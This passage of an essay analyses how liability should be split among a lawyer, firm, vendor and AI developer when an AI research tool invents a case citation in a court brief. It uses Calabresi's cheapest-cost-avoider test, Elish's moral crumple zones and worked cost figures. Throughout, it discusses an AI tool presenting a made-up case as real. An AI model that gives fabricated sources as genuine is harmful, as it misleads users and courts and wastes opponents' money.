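Suppose a lawyer at a small firm uses an AI research tool that its vendor advertises as "hallucination-free". The vendor built the tool on another company's model. The tool makes up one of the 20 cases cited in a brief, the lawyer files the brief without checking the citations, and the opponent spends $10,000 showing that the case doesn't exist.

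If responsibility follows control, the lawyer, firm, vendor and AI developer each bear some. The lawyer decided what went into the brief, and the firm decided whether anyone would review it. The vendor decided whether the assistant could cite a case that is not in any database, and the developer decided how strongly training rewarded the model for guessing. This principle doesn't determine how large each share should be. If the last chance to prevent the error counts most, the lawyer bears nearly all of the responsibility.

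The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more exact test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. At two minutes per case and $400 an hour, looking up the 20 cases would cost the lawyer $267. If an automatic lookup costs the vendor $500,000 a year and its customers write 100,000 briefs a year with the product, the vendor's cost is $5 per brief. By that test, the vendor should pay for the invented case.

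If the case is real but does not support the argument, however, the lawyer can usually prevent the misrepresentation with the least extra work. Software still misses many such errors, and a lawyer has to read the important cases anyway to argue from them. When someone uses a general chatbot directly, there is no vendor in between, so the developer is the company best placed to add a citation lookup.

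Some people would instead make those who profit from AI pay for its mistakes. Suppose the firm charged its client $8,000 for the brief, and the assistant's subscription costs $10 per brief, $1 of which goes to the developer. If everyone paid for a $10,000 loss in proportion to what they kept, the firm would owe about $9,988, the vendor $11 and the developer $1. People who favor the principle are unlikely to want that result. They may want companies to spread the cost among their customers. If one brief in 1,000 caused a $10,000 loss, a surcharge of $10 per brief would cover it, but careful lawyers would then pay for the mistakes of careless ones.

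Calabresi's test is the most useful of the three because it distinguishes between kinds of error. But the test also has to include the cost of applying it, and suing a software company could easily cost more than $10,000. A workable compromise would let the opponent collect the whole sum from the lawyer and firm, who are already before the court. The lawyer and firm could then recover some of it under a warranty if the vendor had promised that every cited case was real.

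### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warns against leaving all the blame for a failure with the person closest to it. She compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the reputation of a machine and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disengaged and suddenly left the pilots to fly a plane they were used to monitoring.

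Lawyers who file invented cases are only partly like those pilots. The pilots had a few minutes and confusing instruments, while a lawyer usually has hours or days and can look up a case in two minutes. Elish's warning applies better to people with less power or time, such as a paralegal, a junior associate, a local counsel who gets the brief on its due date, or a person without a lawyer. According to Brinsa, Rollo's first letter to the court attributed the error to an oversight in a paralegal's check. Will rejected that explanation, and the Kansas court similarly shifted the blame from Doell to the lawyers above him.

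The usual reply to Elish is that sharing liability would make signers less careful. Suppose a lawyer sees a 5% chance that an unchecked brief will lead to a $10,000 bill. The expected cost is $500, so it is worth spending $267 to look up the cases. If the vendor pays half the bill, the lawyer's expected cost falls to $250, and skipping the check becomes cheaper. On these numbers, the lawyer must pay at least 54% of the bill to have a financial reason to check.

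There is a case for limiting how much of the cost of false citations lawyers can pass on to vendors, but not for exempting vendors. A vendor that pays nothing has less reason to be careful, and its carelessness affects every customer. Courts could also require the lawyer to pay the whole fine, even if the vendor contributes to the opponent's costs.

### When the user lies on purpose

If the lawyer asks the assistant for a convincing fake case, or deletes its warning that it found no source, the lawyer has almost all the control. The lawyer can also prevent the harm most easily, by not lying. Dividing the costs according to profit would still give the same result as before, which is a good reason not to rely on that principle alone.

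The table shows a division that takes account of these arguments. It is a proposal and not a description of current law.

| | Careless lawyer | Lawyer who falsifies deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Pays the opponent and any fine, but may recover part of the opponent's costs from the vendor | Pays everything and recovers nothing |
| Firm | Shares the bill unless the lawyer got around a working check | The same, but can recover its share from the lawyer |
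| Vendor | Contributes if its product presented an invented case as real | Nothing, if the product marked the case as having no source |
| Developer | Contributes mainly when people use its chatbot directly | Nothing, unless the model wrote a fake case that the user had said was for a court |

The firm's share of responsibility changes least between a lawyer who invents a case and one who copies a fake case from a chatbot, because the same precaution would catch either fake. A colleague who looks up every cited case before filing will find that the fake one does not exist.
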